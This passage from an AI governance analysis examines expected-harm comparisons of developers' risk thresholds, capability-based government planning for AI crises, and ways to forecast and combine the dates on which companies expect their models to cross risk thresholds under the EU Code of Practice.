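In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) propose comparing developers' thresholds by the harm they allow. OpenAI's cyber thresholds describe what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's is based on additional expected harm. A model could therefore cross OpenAI's High threshold, one level below Critical, without crossing Google DeepMind's. Anthropic has not set a cyber threshold.

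For each type of attack, the proposal calculates

expected annual harm = number of attempts × probability of success × harm per success,

and subtracts the harm that would have happened without AI. Suppose, with invented figures, that criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 2% succeed, and each success costs $10 million. The expected harm is $200 million. If AI increases the attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 4%, the expected harm is $600 million, of which $400 million is due to AI.

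The result depends heavily on the probability of success. If a developer knows only that this probability is between 3% and 10%, the additional harm is between $250 million and $1.3 billion, so the model might or might not exceed a limit of $1 billion. The calculation also accounts for how the developer releases the model. If restricting access to trusted users cut the additional harm to a fifth, it would be at most $260 million, which is under the limit even though the model's abilities are the same.

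Attacks usually have several stages, and the proposal multiplies the probabilities of success at each stage, given that the earlier ones succeeded. A moderate disagreement about each stage can therefore become a large disagreement about the harm. With four stages, a 50% chance at each gives an overall success rate of about 6%, while a 70% chance at each gives 24%, about four times as high.

Possibility theory handles such chains less well. If each stage has a possibility of 0.7 and analysts combine the stages by taking the minimum, the result is 0.7 whether there are four stages or forty. The result therefore doesn't reflect how many steps a biological weapon takes, which is important because each step can fail.

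The proposal's numbers are not yet ready for policy, because Anterola and colleagues chose illustrative values for attack volumes, success probabilities and the effects of release conditions. For biological risk, they found too little evidence to support any threshold. For AI research, they based the threshold on whether a model breaks the trend in AI progress instead of on expected harm. Anthropic therefore could not have used the method to judge whether Opus 4 had crossed its biological threshold, because the necessary probabilities were missing. Researchers could still use the method to decide which probabilities to estimate first.

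### Preparing without probabilities

Governments can prepare for an AI system to cross a capability threshold without estimating how likely that is. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) adapts a method from defence planning. "Capability" here means something a government can do, such as shutting down a dangerous AI system.

The scenarios cover four classes of crisis: biological attacks, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and concentration of power. Within each class, three yes-or-no features vary, such as whether someone intended the crisis, which gives eight combinations. The scenarios are chosen to be varied rather than likely. Raters then judge whether each government capability applies in each scenario, whether the government could deploy it in time, whether it has a substitute, how effective it is, and what harm it might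 do to others.

A government can apply different decision rules to the same ratings. A "no-regret" rule counts the scenarios in which a capability helps without serious side effects. A worst-case rule counts only the most severe scenarios, and only if the capability has no substitute.

In the pilot, most rules gave similar rankings, with the ability to mobilise institutions and to act jointly with other countries near the top. The exception was a rule that counted only decisive capabilities, under which mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios and containing deployed AI systems qualified in 32%. If the rankings remain similar in a larger study, governments could start preparing before they agree on how cautious to be. Mengesha and colleagues treat these results as tentative because they rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice.

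Analysts still need judgement when they leave out probabilities. Including a scenario gives it a possibility above zero. Counting scenarios also gives each one equal weight, so the result depends on the list, as it does when a forecaster divides probability evenly. For example, a capability that helps in all eight cyber scenarios and none of the eight biological ones helps in 50% of the scenarios. If planners split each cyber scenario into two, the figure rises to 16 out of 24, or 67%, without any new evidence. Fixing the features in advance, as Mengesha and colleagues do, makes such choices visible but not neutral.

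A government can use the method to work out what it would need on the day a developer announces that a threshold has been crossed, including who would act and with what legal powers. The method cannot determine whether Astra crossed a threshold or how much OpenAI should spend on safeguards.

### Dates under the EU Code of Practice

A developer can also be asked to forecast when it will cross a threshold. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission describes as a voluntary tool for complying with the AI Act, has a safety and security chapter that is relevant only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models. A company that signs the chapter defines tiers of risk and estimates when it will have a model beyond the highest tier its models have reached. The estimate may be a time range or a probability distribution, and the company has to justify it,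 including its assumptions and uncertainties.

A time range such as "2027 to 2029" gives dates but no probabilities. It could mean that the company rules out every other date, or only that it is 50% confident the crossing will happen in those years. If the company states its level of confidence, a reader can convert the range into a possibility distribution, as with Cotra's forecast. A company that prefers probability ranges could give lower and upper probabilities of crossing the threshold by the end of each year, which would give regulators more information than a time range alone.

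Companies may also draw on estimates they produce together. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that members of the Commission's taskforce of signatories discussed combining companies' estimates into an overall view of the industry. The usual ways of combining expert opinions would be wrong for this, because each company is forecasting its own models. If one company expects to cross a threshold between 2027 and 2029 and another expects to cross it between 2028 and 2031, the first crossing by either will come between 2027 and 2029, and averaging the two ranges would put it too late.

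If two companies each have a 30% chance of crossing the threshold by the end of 2027, the chance that at least one does is 51% if the crossings are independent, and between 30% and 60% if nobody knows how they are related. Under the max rule, if each crossing has a possibility of 0.3, the possibility of at least one is also only 0.3. A regulator who wants to know when the first model will cross the threshold should therefore combine the companies' estimates as probabilities.
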